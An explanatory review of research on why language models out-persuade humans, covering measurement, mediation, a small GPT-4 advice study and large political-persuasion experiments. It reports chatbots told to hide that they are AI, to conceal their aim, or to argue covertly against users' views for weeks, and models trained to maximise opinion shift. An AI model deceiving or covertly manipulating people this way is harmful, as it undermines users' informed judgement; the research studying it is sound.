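# Why language models may out-persuade humans: volume, vocabulary, practical detail and agreeableness

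## What is being compared and how persuasion is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a typed conversation, they can shift a person's view of a policy, a political candidate or a personal decision. Researchers have run a number of experiments comparing them with human persuaders given the same task, and in the largest recent ones the models were more persuasive. Explaining this result is harder than establishing it because a model differs from a human persuader in many ways at once. It writes more, answers faster, and tends to differ in vocabulary, practical detail and agreeableness.

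Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence other people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. The persuader makes the attempt, and the persuadee is the person whose view or choice the persuader is trying to influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, defines persuasion more narrowly, as changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and counts deception as manipulation. The usual measurements do not separate persuasion in this narrower sense from manipulation, because they record how far the persuadee's answer moved, regardless of the quality of the reasons that moved it.

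### Measuring a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the shift in agreement or behaviour that a conversation causes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement by asking each persuadee three questions about a policy stance, on scales from 0 to 100, and averaging the answers. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which a chatbot discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The two sides took turns typing, for two to ten turns, and then the persuadee answered the same three questions again.

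Random assignment matters because people who would choose to argue with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than people who would not, and assigning them by chance spreads both kinds across the groups. The control conversation is needed because people's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice, even if nobody has argued with them in between. Subtracting the control group's drift from the change in the other group leaves the change that the persuader caused.

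In a hypothetical experiment, 300 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars" and are randomly assigned to three kinds of conversation, with 100 people in each.

| Conversation | Average before | Average after | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 40 | 54 | +14 | 14 − 2 = 12 points |
| Human persuader | 40 | 48 | +8 | 8 − 2 = 6 points |
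| Control | 40 | 42 | +2 | none, by definition |

The AI's advantage over the human persuaders is 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. In practice, random groups never start with exactly the same average score, so researchers make the same comparison using a regression that adjusts for each person's starting score and the issue under discussion.

An effect of 12 points can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. The choice of unit also changes how large a result looks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved a three-question index by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. The same conversation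 shifted the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

Studies also measure different outcomes. Some record attitudes, while others record intentions or actual behaviour, such as donating. Others ask people how effective a message seemed, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may overstate persuasion. Someone can find a conversation partner impressive without changing their opinion.

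### Two routes to a changed mind

Psychologists often describe persuasion with the elaboration likelihood model, in which a message can persuade by two routes. On the central route, people weigh the arguments and shift their views because the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues other than the arguments, such as the speaker's apparent expertise, the length of the case or a pleasant feeling about the exchange. Which route dominates depends on how motivated and able the person is to think the matter through. Someone choosing a graduate school has reason to examine each claim about fees and job prospects, while someone with a passing interest in transport policy may just notice that the other side seems to know a great deal.

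The same feature can persuade by either route. A long reply full of figures may give a careful reader more to weigh or simply impress a careless one, and a measured shift in agreement does not show which happened. Researchers also disagree about which route particular features belong to. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) places the language of a post on the central route and the writer's position in the social network on the peripheral one, although an impressive vocabulary could easily act as a peripheral cue to expertise. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that LLMs are stronger on the central route, through analysis and information, while humans keep an edge in emotion, relationships and shared identity. Their interpretation rests on a handful of experiments, few of which measured participants' thought processes.

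According to the persuasion knowledge model, a related theory, people who notice an attempt to persuade them may resist it or examine it more closely. The same words can therefore have a different effect depending on whether the persuadee suspects a machine or an agenda behind them.

### Mediators, and the split into direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a feature through which a cause has part of its effect. Suppose that in the invented experiment the AI made 20 more fact-checkable claims per conversation than the human persuaders did, a fact-checkable claim being a statement specific enough for someone to check it as true or false. Call this difference *a*. Suppose also that, among people who talked to the same kind of persuader, each additional claim went with another 0.2 points of agreement. Call this *b*. The AI's total advantage, *c*, then divides into two parts:

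- indirect effect, through the claims: *a* × *b* = 20 × 0.2 = 4 points
- direct effect, *c*′: *c* − *a* × *b* = 6 − 4 = 2 points

On these numbers, the claims account for two thirds of the advantage. Calling the remaining 2 points the "direct effect" is a little misleading, since they cover everything else about the AI, including any unmeasured mediators.

Of the two factors in the product, *a* is estimated more reliably than *b*. Persuadees were assigned to the AI at random, so *c* and *a* are sound estimates of what the AI changed. The number of claims was not randomized, so *b* is only a correlation. A curious persuadee may ask more questions, draw out more claims and already be more willing to change their mind, which would make *b* too large. Features also overlap. Longer messages contain more claims, so if length persuades for some other reason, the estimate for claims will include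 part of that effect.

Indirect effects can also cancel each other out. *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* points out that a treatment may act through a mediator even when its total effect is zero. For example, a model might gain four points by making more claims and lose four by sounding cold. A draw between humans and models in the early results could therefore hide two real differences.

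### From mixed results to a lead for the models

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, sorts the experiments into those where LLMs persuaded as well as humans, those where they did better and those where they did worse.

Results can depend heavily on how an experiment is set up. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short online debates on assigned sides, against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one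 64% of the time. Without the details, the estimated increase was 22%, with a confidence interval from −16% to +77%, too wide to tell whether GPT-4 had an advantage or a disadvantage.

The original article also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error; the corrected *P* value is 0.07. The experiment therefore no longer shows that tailoring gave GPT-4 its advantage. It is also a poor guide to what a model does when it writes freely, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage of the debate. The humans wrote longer texts than GPT-4 did, so any benefit from volume was theirs.

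Hölbling and colleagues pooled the seven studies available in May 2025, which had 17,422 participants in total and yielded 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. They expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so on average there was no detectable difference. But the estimates varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

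To explain that spread, they looked for moderators, conditions under which an effect grows or shrinks. The model, the topic and the format (live conversation or single message) made no significant difference individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, LLMs did 0.49 standard deviations worse with single messages than in conversation, and 0.22 standard deviations worse on politics than on health.

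These figures need caution, as Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysis fits six coefficients to only twelve estimates. Also, every GPT-3 estimate came from single messages and every Claude estimate from live conversation, so only the four GPT-4 estimates can separate the effect of the model from that of the format. One coefficient even implies that the old GPT-3 models outperformed GPT-4. The apparent benefit of conversation is plausible and consistent with later experiments, but the meta-analysis does not establish it.

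Its newest models date from early 2025. In a later comparison, from 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that frontier models, the most capable of their time, shifted views about five percentage points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The proposed explanations have to account for that lead.

### The laboratory and the world

Several writers accept this result but doubt that it carries over to ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, rates present AI between the median human and the median professional. This rating is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch's definition of persuasion includes relationship-building, mass persuasion, capturing attention and deception. A short conversation with a paid volunteer does not test most of these, so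 a model could outperform professionals in typed argument and still be less persuasive than them across the wider range.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a post also published on the forum LessWrong, looks for evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments and finds little. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation, since advertisements can't respond to viewers and polling errors have many possible causes. In a more relevant example, one campaign sent chatbots to canvass by text message, and 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. This shows how hard it is to start a conversation, but not whether the chatbots changed the opinions of the few who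 stayed. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because their participants have already agreed to listen. Simon also sees getting people's attention as the bottleneck.

The best evidence on this dispute comes from Velez and colleagues, who measured both situations in one sample. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version carried a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of what a single open conversation achieved with other participants. On the question about $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

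One reason was that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the instruction did reach. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained argument. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per hidden conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. This difference is consistent with the idea that volume persuades, but it doesn't isolate the effect of volume, because the hidden messages were also more restrained and many arrived weeks before the final survey.

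The effects also fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their persuadees again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it takes place. Influence in the world also depends on how often such conversations happen and how long their effects last. The dispute is mostly about this frequency and duration, and it doesn't overturn the finding that models are more persuasive within a conversation.

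### Four proposed explanations

In *Should I go vegan* (2025), Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human persuaders on everyday decisions. In the University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), co-author Vered Shwartz, a computer scientist there, gave four reasons for the model's success. The model made more arguments and wrote far more text than the humans did. It used more long words, which perhaps made it seem more authoritative. It offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands or universities to apply to. It also agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries, which made the conversation more enjoyable.

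## The 2025 study that proposed the four explanations

Shwartz's four reasons come from one small experiment, which Chockkalingam and colleagues presented at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025. They measured how far each persuadee moved and sorted everything the persuaders wrote into categories such as arguments, questions and practical advice. Readers can therefore compare what GPT-4 did more of than the human persuaders with what accompanied persuasion.

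### How the experiment worked

The conversations were about whether to go to graduate school, switch to a vegan diet or buy an electric car. Chockkalingam and colleagues picked these topics because they are fairly apolitical and have no obviously right answer. They recruited 33 people through the freelancing site Upwork and social media, and randomly assigned 22 to be persuadees and 11 to be persuaders. The persuaders were not specialists. Of all 33 participants, ten had belonged to a debate club and 24 had some experience of persuasive writing, mostly from school or college.

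Each persuadee played a persona that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written from a list of characteristics such as age, savings, allergies and willingness to cook. One persona was Ethan, a 34-year-old schoolteacher with a wife and two young children. Ethan likes the environmental case for electric cars but worries about the cost and about whether one would suit the family. The persuadee playing Ethan discussed this dilemma with an "advisor" for at least five turns. Before and after the conversation, the persuadee rated from 1 to 10 how likely Ethan was to buy the car. The persuadee also rated how pleasant the conversation had been.

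Each persuadee had one conversation with a human and one with GPT-4, on different topics and in varying order. Each of the 21 personas, seven per topic, appeared once with a human persuader and once with GPT-4, for a total of 42 conversations. The study had no control conversation, so the changes in rating include any drift that would have happened anyway. This matters less when comparing GPT-4 with the humans, since drift should affect both about equally.

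The researchers tried to disguise GPT-4 by telling it not to reveal that it was an AI, to avoid lists and to write at most five sentences per message, and by holding back each reply for 10 to 15 seconds. These measures restricted length and speed, two features that might explain its success. Without these limits, GPT-4 would probably have written even more.

The human persuaders received a list of ready-made arguments, along with tips to be clear and concise and to focus on one or two arguments, because more could dilute the message. According to an appendix, these tips were only for humans, although the main text and UBC's press account both suggest that GPT-4 received general advice too. If the appendix is right, the humans wrote less and made fewer arguments partly because the researchers had asked them to. They used an average of 1.4 different arguments per conversation, in line with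 the tips.

### What GPT-4 did differently

Persuadees raised their ratings by an average of 1.1 points after talking to GPT-4 and 0.5 points after talking to a human. GPT-4's lead was largest on the vegan diet (1.4 against 0.4) and graduate school (1.3 against 0.6). On electric cars, the average increases were 0.7 and 0.6, and over seven conversations that gap totals less than one rating point. Chockkalingam and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data contained fewer texts about electric cars, but with so few conversations per topic, the difference between topics may be due to chance.

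The overall gap of 0.6 points is also uncertain. The paper gives no standard deviations or significance test for it. Two persuadees playing the same persona differed by an average of one point in their starting ratings. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, and all 42 conversations counted as separate observations, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 1.2. The later, much larger experiments are better evidence that models out-persuade people. This study is more useful for its record of what the persuaders wrote.

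The table gives averages per conversation, with each category's share of the persuader's sentences in brackets. Logistical support is advice that makes a decision easier to carry out, and validation is agreement, understanding or support. Discovery questions are about the persuadee. Big words have seven or more letters, and the text-analysis program LIWC measures them as a percentage of all words.

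| | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 400 |
| Duration | 14 min 41 s | 10 min 34 s |
| Argument sentences | 2 (21%) | 8.1 (32%) |
| Different arguments | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Logistical support | 1.5 (16%) | 6.6 (26%) |
| Validation | 2 (21%) | 4.6 (18%) |
| Discovery questions | 1.7 (18%) | 0.8 (3%) |
| Farewells | 0.8 (9%) | 3.1 (12%) |
| Big words | 15 | 28 |
| Pleasantness rating | 6.9 | 8.0 |

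Ethan's two conversations illustrate these numbers. The human persuader typed in lower case, asked about Ethan's finances and focused on money, pointing out that Ethan could lease a car instead of buying one. GPT-4 asked no questions. It argued that electric cars are durable and cost less to run, and that many regions offer tax credits or rebates. It suggested considering Nissan and Chevrolet and looking at dealers' certified used cars, and it used words like "longevity" and "investment".

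The same conversation shows how much the counts depend on judgement. The human told Ethan that the cheapest electric cars cost $200 to $300 a month after a deposit of a couple of thousand dollars. Chockkalingam and colleagues describe this as playing down a worry about money, and contrast it with GPT-4's concrete help. But a price is also practical information, so another reader might have counted it as logistical support. The researchers labelled the sentences by hand and do not report whether two people labelling independently would have agreed.

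GPT-4 made more different arguments than the humans did (2.3 against 1.4) and spent more sentences on each one (about three and a half, compared with about one and a half). The difference in the number of argument sentences is therefore much larger than the difference in the number of different arguments.

Across all categories, GPT-4 wrote about 25 sentences and a human about 9. UBC's account calls GPT-4 more verbose, "writing eight sentences to every human persuader's two", but those figures count only argument sentences. GPT-4 also wrote more validating sentences, because it wrote more of nearly everything. Validation made up 18% of what GPT-4 wrote and 21% of what the humans wrote, so the account's statement that GPT-4 agreed with people more often is true of the number of validating sentences but not of their share.

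### Which features went with persuasion

A feature can be more common in GPT-4's messages without making them more persuasive. To look for features that might matter, Chockkalingam and colleagues correlated each one with the change in the persuadee's rating. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if conversations with more of a feature tended to have larger changes, negative if they tended to have smaller ones, and near zero if there was no straight-line relationship.

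| | Human | GPT-4 | All 42 | 95% interval for all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistical support | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.66 |
| Pleasantness | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Argument sentences | −0.14 | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.17 to 0.43 |
| Different arguments | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.37 to 0.24 |
| Validation | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.21 | −0.48 to 0.10 |
| Discovery questions | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.46 | −0.67 to −0.18 |

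The correlations are from the paper, and the intervals are calculated from them as explained below. Practical help is the best supported of the four explanations, with a positive correlation in both groups. It may not cause persuasion, though, since people may ask where to start because they are already persuaded.

The findings on agreeableness are mixed. People were persuaded more in conversations they found pleasant, but less in conversations with a larger share of validation, perhaps because persuaders offer more validation to people who are resisting. These figures are no evidence that validation made GPT-4 pleasant to talk to.

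The correlations include neither big words nor the total number of words. The evidence for vocabulary is that GPT-4 used more long words and persuaded more, and the theory connecting the two is the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's opinion of them in others. An advisor with an impressive vocabulary might therefore seem more accurate. Persuadees were not asked how authoritative or knowledgeable they found either persuader, so the experiment did not test this.

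For three of the features in the table (logistical support, validation and discovery questions), the correlations use shares of the persuader's sentences rather than counts. Shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for one kind of sentence means a smaller share for the rest. A negative correlation for validation could mean that validation puts people off, or just that it took the place of something more useful.

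Discovery questions are the clearest case of this. Conversations with more of them produced smaller changes, even though finding out about someone ought to help a persuader choose the right argument. The human persuaders did find out more. Chockkalingam and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-4 only the persuadee's side of each conversation and asking it to reconstruct the persona. On all three topics, the reconstructions were closer to the original when the persuadee had talked to a human, although the scores for electric cars were nearly equal (73.4 against 72.8).

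The researchers think this is because human persuaders usually sent only one or two sentences at a time, so a question used up space that could have gone to advice. Among the humans, the correlation between discovery questions and logistical support was −0.6. Some also knew too little to give much advice, and reported searching Google during the conversation or told the persuadee that they did not know.

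### Why the correlation for arguments changes sign

Argument sentences correlate with persuasion at +0.14 across all 42 conversations, but at −0.20 among GPT-4's conversations and −0.14 among the humans'. It seems odd that a correlation could be negative in both groups but positive overall.

This pattern is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with a drug. Higher doses go with worse recovery among both men and women. But if one sex takes higher doses and also recovers better for some other reason, higher doses go with better recovery in the combined data. In the UBC experiment, GPT-4's conversations contained many more argument sentences and also produced larger changes. Pooling the two groups therefore creates an upward slope from the humans' results to GPT-4's, whatever the slope within each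 group.

The size of this effect is easiest to see from the covariance, which is a correlation before rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, gives a formula that splits the covariance of pooled data into a part from inside the groups and a part from the difference between their averages. For two groups of 21, it is

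pooled covariance = (20 × *C*₁ + 20 × *C*₂ + 10.5 × *D*ₓ × *D*ᵧ) / 41

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the covariances inside the two groups, and *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ are the differences between the groups' averages. GPT-4 used 8.1 − 2 = 6.1 more argument sentences and produced 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 points more change. The last term therefore contributes 10.5 × 6.1 × 0.6 / 41 = +0.94.

The other two terms depend on how much conversations varied within each group, which the paper does not report. Suppose the number of argument sentences had a standard deviation of 3 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the humans, and changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups. The two negative correlations then contribute −0.40. The total is +0.54, which rescales to a correlation of 0.14, matching the published one. Other standard deviations could give the same result, but the example shows how the difference between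 the groups can outweigh the negative correlation within each.

Saccenti also simulated a case in which two variables were almost uncorrelated within each group. The pooled correlation was 0.76 because one group had higher averages on both variables.

The correlations within each group are more informative about why GPT-4 persuades more, because they compare people who talked to the same kind of persuader. In the mediation arithmetic described earlier, GPT-4's additional argument sentences make *a* large and positive, but *b* is negative. Taken at face value, the extra arguments reduced GPT-4's advantage. Pooling the groups also inflates the correlations for logistical support and pleasantness, the features that look best. Their overall correlations are higher than those in either group because GPT-4 was ahead on both features and on persuasion.

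Separating the groups doesn't remove every distortion, though. GPT-4 persuaded least on electric cars, where it used 10.6 argument sentences per conversation, compared with 8.1 on the vegan diet and 5.5 on graduate school. (The printed total for the vegan diet is 5.7, but this leaves out the arguments about health.) The negative correlation among GPT-4's conversations could therefore arise partly because electric cars were harder to argue for, rather than because arguing more made GPT-4 less persuasive. Kievit and colleagues make the general point that a pattern within subgroups can still have several possible causes.

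### How uncertain the correlations are

Small samples produce unstable correlations. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose sampling error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 / √(*N* − 3)

For logistical support across all 42 conversations, *r* = 0.45 gives *z* = 0.485, and the standard error is 1 / √39 = 0.160. The limits 1.96 standard errors either side of *z* are 0.171 and 0.798. Converting these back to correlations gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.66, which ranges from a weak relationship to a strong one.

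Each group has only 21 conversations, so the correlations within groups are more uncertain. GPT-4's correlation of 0.40 for logistical support has an interval from about −0.04 to 0.71, which is compatible with no relationship. The negative correlations for argument sentences are no more certain. GPT-4's interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.25 and the humans' from about −0.54 to 0.31, so they don't show that arguing more backfires.

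With 21 conversations, a correlation must be above about 0.43 or below about −0.43 for its confidence interval to exclude zero. Chockkalingam and colleagues report eighteen correlations within the groups, for nine features, and only the −0.52 for GPT-4's discovery questions is that strong. Eighteen independent tests of features unrelated to persuasion would be expected to produce about one such result by chance. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) used simulations to show that reliably estimating a correlation of the size typical in psychology takes around 250 observations.

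Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that every observation is independent. As *Repeated Measures Correlation* explains, this assumption fails when the same participant supplies more than one data point. Persuadees appear twice in the pooled data, once with each kind of persuader, and someone who tends to change their ratings a lot will do so both times. In the human conversations, each persuadee appears only once, but each persuader had two conversations, so one talented or lazy persuader affects two of the 21 results.

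### Role-play and recognition

The ratings record what persuadees thought an invented person would do. Someone playing Ethan can raise the rating by three points without having to pay for a car. The personas may also have made practical help more persuasive, because GPT-3.5 wrote them around practical obstacles such as a nut allergy, a tight budget or a dislike of cooking. An advisor who deals with the obstacle gives the persuadee an obvious reason to raise the rating. A voter with a settled view on immigration has no comparable obstacle for a chatbot to remove, so the correlation for logistical support may not carry over to politics. The experiment also did not test whether the change would have lasted beyond the conversation.

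The disguise also failed, as nearly all the persuadees reported that they could tell when they were talking to GPT-4 from the amount of text, the speed and the style. Another possible explanation for the result is therefore that people defer to a machine because they expect it to be well informed. In that case, long messages and long words would matter mainly as signs that the advisor was an AI.

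Two other experiments make this less likely. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a test on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI had written the message and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

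Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was an AI. Since 98% to 99% of people recognised the chatbot even without the notice, the study shows that reminding people they are talking to an AI has little effect when they already know it. It doesn't show what would have happened if they had taken the chatbot for a human.

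A third group in the same experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The effect fell to 6.3 points. People's beliefs about a persuader's purpose therefore seem to matter more than whether they think it is a machine. The UBC persuadees believed they were consulting an advisor, and the researchers described the human and AI persuaders in the same way. That belief may have made everyone easier to persuade, but it would explain GPT-4's lead only if people were more likely to suspect a human advisor than an AI of having an agenda.

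## The number of claims in a conversation

In the UBC experiment, GPT-4 wrote about four times as many argument sentences as the human persuaders did. Larger experiments usually count fact-checkable claims instead. For example, a persuader who cites five separate figures to argue that electric cars save money has made one argument but five claims.

Making more claims could make a speaker more persuasive in at least three ways. The simplest is that each claim adds a little evidence. Someone who hears that a policy is cheap, has worked abroad and has doctors' support has more reason to back it than someone who hears only one of these things. If so, ten claims should persuade about ten times as much as one, provided they are equally good and don't repeat each other.

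Another possibility is that most claims have no effect, but making more of them raises the chance of including the one that matters to a particular person. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of addressing that person's real concern. The chance that at least one of *n* claims addresses it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five claims, 64% for twenty and 87% for forty. The first twenty claims therefore add much more than the next twenty. The average effect would also come from a minority of people changing their views a lot while the rest barely changed theirs.

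Finally, people may take the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as evidence of strength if the compelling messages they have seen were usually longer and more detailed. This is a peripheral route to persuasion, so poor claims should work almost as well as good ones on anyone who isn't examining them.

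### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults in total. Each person talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. The models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in early 2025. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

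The researchers randomly varied the model, any extra training in persuasion, whether the model had information about the person it was trying to persuade, and which of eight strategies it was told to follow. They did not include human persuaders, so the experiments can show what makes one AI conversation more persuasive than another, but they can't directly show why models beat people. Hackenburg and colleagues provided part of the missing evidence in the 2026 comparison, where they found that claim counts predicted persuasion by humans as well as by AI.

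The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, leaving out anything obvious or widely known. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their average results correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so agreement could be lower for models that write differently.

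### Asking for information

Every model had instructions to persuade. The basic prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible, while the other seven prompts each described a strategy. The table shows results from the third experiment, which used only advanced commercial models.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
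| Information | Supply facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the persuadee's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
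| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Asking the model for information was the most persuasive strategy, with an average effect of 10.60 percentage points across all three experiments, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next-best strategy, the mixture, gained 1.37 points over the basic prompt. Because the strategies were assigned at random, the prompts caused these gains.

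The two strategies with the fewest claims also persuaded least, but the norms prompt does not fit the pattern. It led models to make almost as many claims as the debate prompt did, but was about two points less persuasive. Across all the experiments, it was no more persuasive than the basic prompt, even though it produced more claims in each one. A statement about how many people support a policy is as easy to check as one about what the policy costs, and adds as much to the count of claims, but it may give people less reason to change their minds.

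Deep canvassing may also have done poorly for reasons other than a shortage of claims. Human canvassers have used the technique successfully, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it may work less well for a machine because people see AI as less empathic. Questions also use up turns, and these conversations had only about seven.

### The estimate of 0.3 points per claim

The study's best-known figure is that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). To estimate it, the researchers averaged the number of claims and the final level of agreement for each of the eight prompts in each of four sets of conversations, two of which came from the first experiment. They then fitted a line through the 32 pairs of averages.

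Comparing prompts instead of individual conversations avoids the problem of curious persuadees, because they were equally likely to receive any prompt. But the number of claims was not itself randomized. The information strategy also included instructions to lead with the most compelling evidence, focus on facts the person was unlikely to know, explain complex material simply and address misconceptions. Each of these could persuade people without more claims. The 0.30 therefore combines the effect of the claims with the effects of everything else that changed with them, including message length.

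The figure also hides a good deal of variation. Dividing the information prompt's gain in agreement over the basic prompt by its additional claims gives the following results:

| Conversations | Additional claims | Additional agreement (points) | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first set | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| Experiment 1, second set | 6.4 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.36 |
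| Experiment 3 | 17.5 | 2.8 | 0.16 |

The third experiment had by far the most additional claims and the smallest return on each one. Diminishing returns could explain this, but the experiments also used different models. The 2026 analysis allows for diminishing returns by using the logarithm of the claim count, so going from five claims to ten has the same estimated effect as going from ten to twenty. Multiplying 0.30 by a very large number of claims would probably overestimate their effect.

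A flattening curve fits the idea that a long list is more likely to include the claim that matters, but it also fits the other two explanations if later claims are weaker or repeat earlier ones. If the main difficulty were finding the right claim for each person, information about the person should help a great deal, but in the experiments it added only 0.43 points. This is only weak evidence against the long-list explanation, because a model can also learn what someone cares about from their replies.

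Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. They predicted each condition's average number of claims from its model, prompt and other settings, then compared how well this prediction and a direct prediction of persuasion accounted for people's final attitudes. The percentages describe differences between conditions, most of which come from the model and the prompt, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. They are also correlations, so they include any effect of other features that rise and fall with the number of claims.

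Persuadees also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Across prompts, this rating correlated with persuasion at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the claim count, though both estimates are imprecise. How much people feel they learned may matter more than how many claims a model makes. Alternatively, people who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they must have learned something.

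### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion. Their most successful method used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source Llama models, this added 2.32 points to an effect of about 7.3 points. A simpler method, training the models to imitate successful conversations, added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

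Hackenburg and colleagues note that the reward model increased the number of claims as well as persuasion. But it added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. The same calculation for the commercial models in the third experiment gives 0.10 of 0.80 points. Most of the benefit must have come from something else, such as better claims, better timing or a more suitable tone, so the reward model's effect is better evidence that other factors matter than that the number of claims matters most.

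The developers' own training made a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Without the information prompt, the newer version made 9.4 claims per conversation and the older one made 2.9. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for a little under 2 of the 3.5 points. OpenAI changed many things between the two versions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the claims either.

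### Taking the facts away

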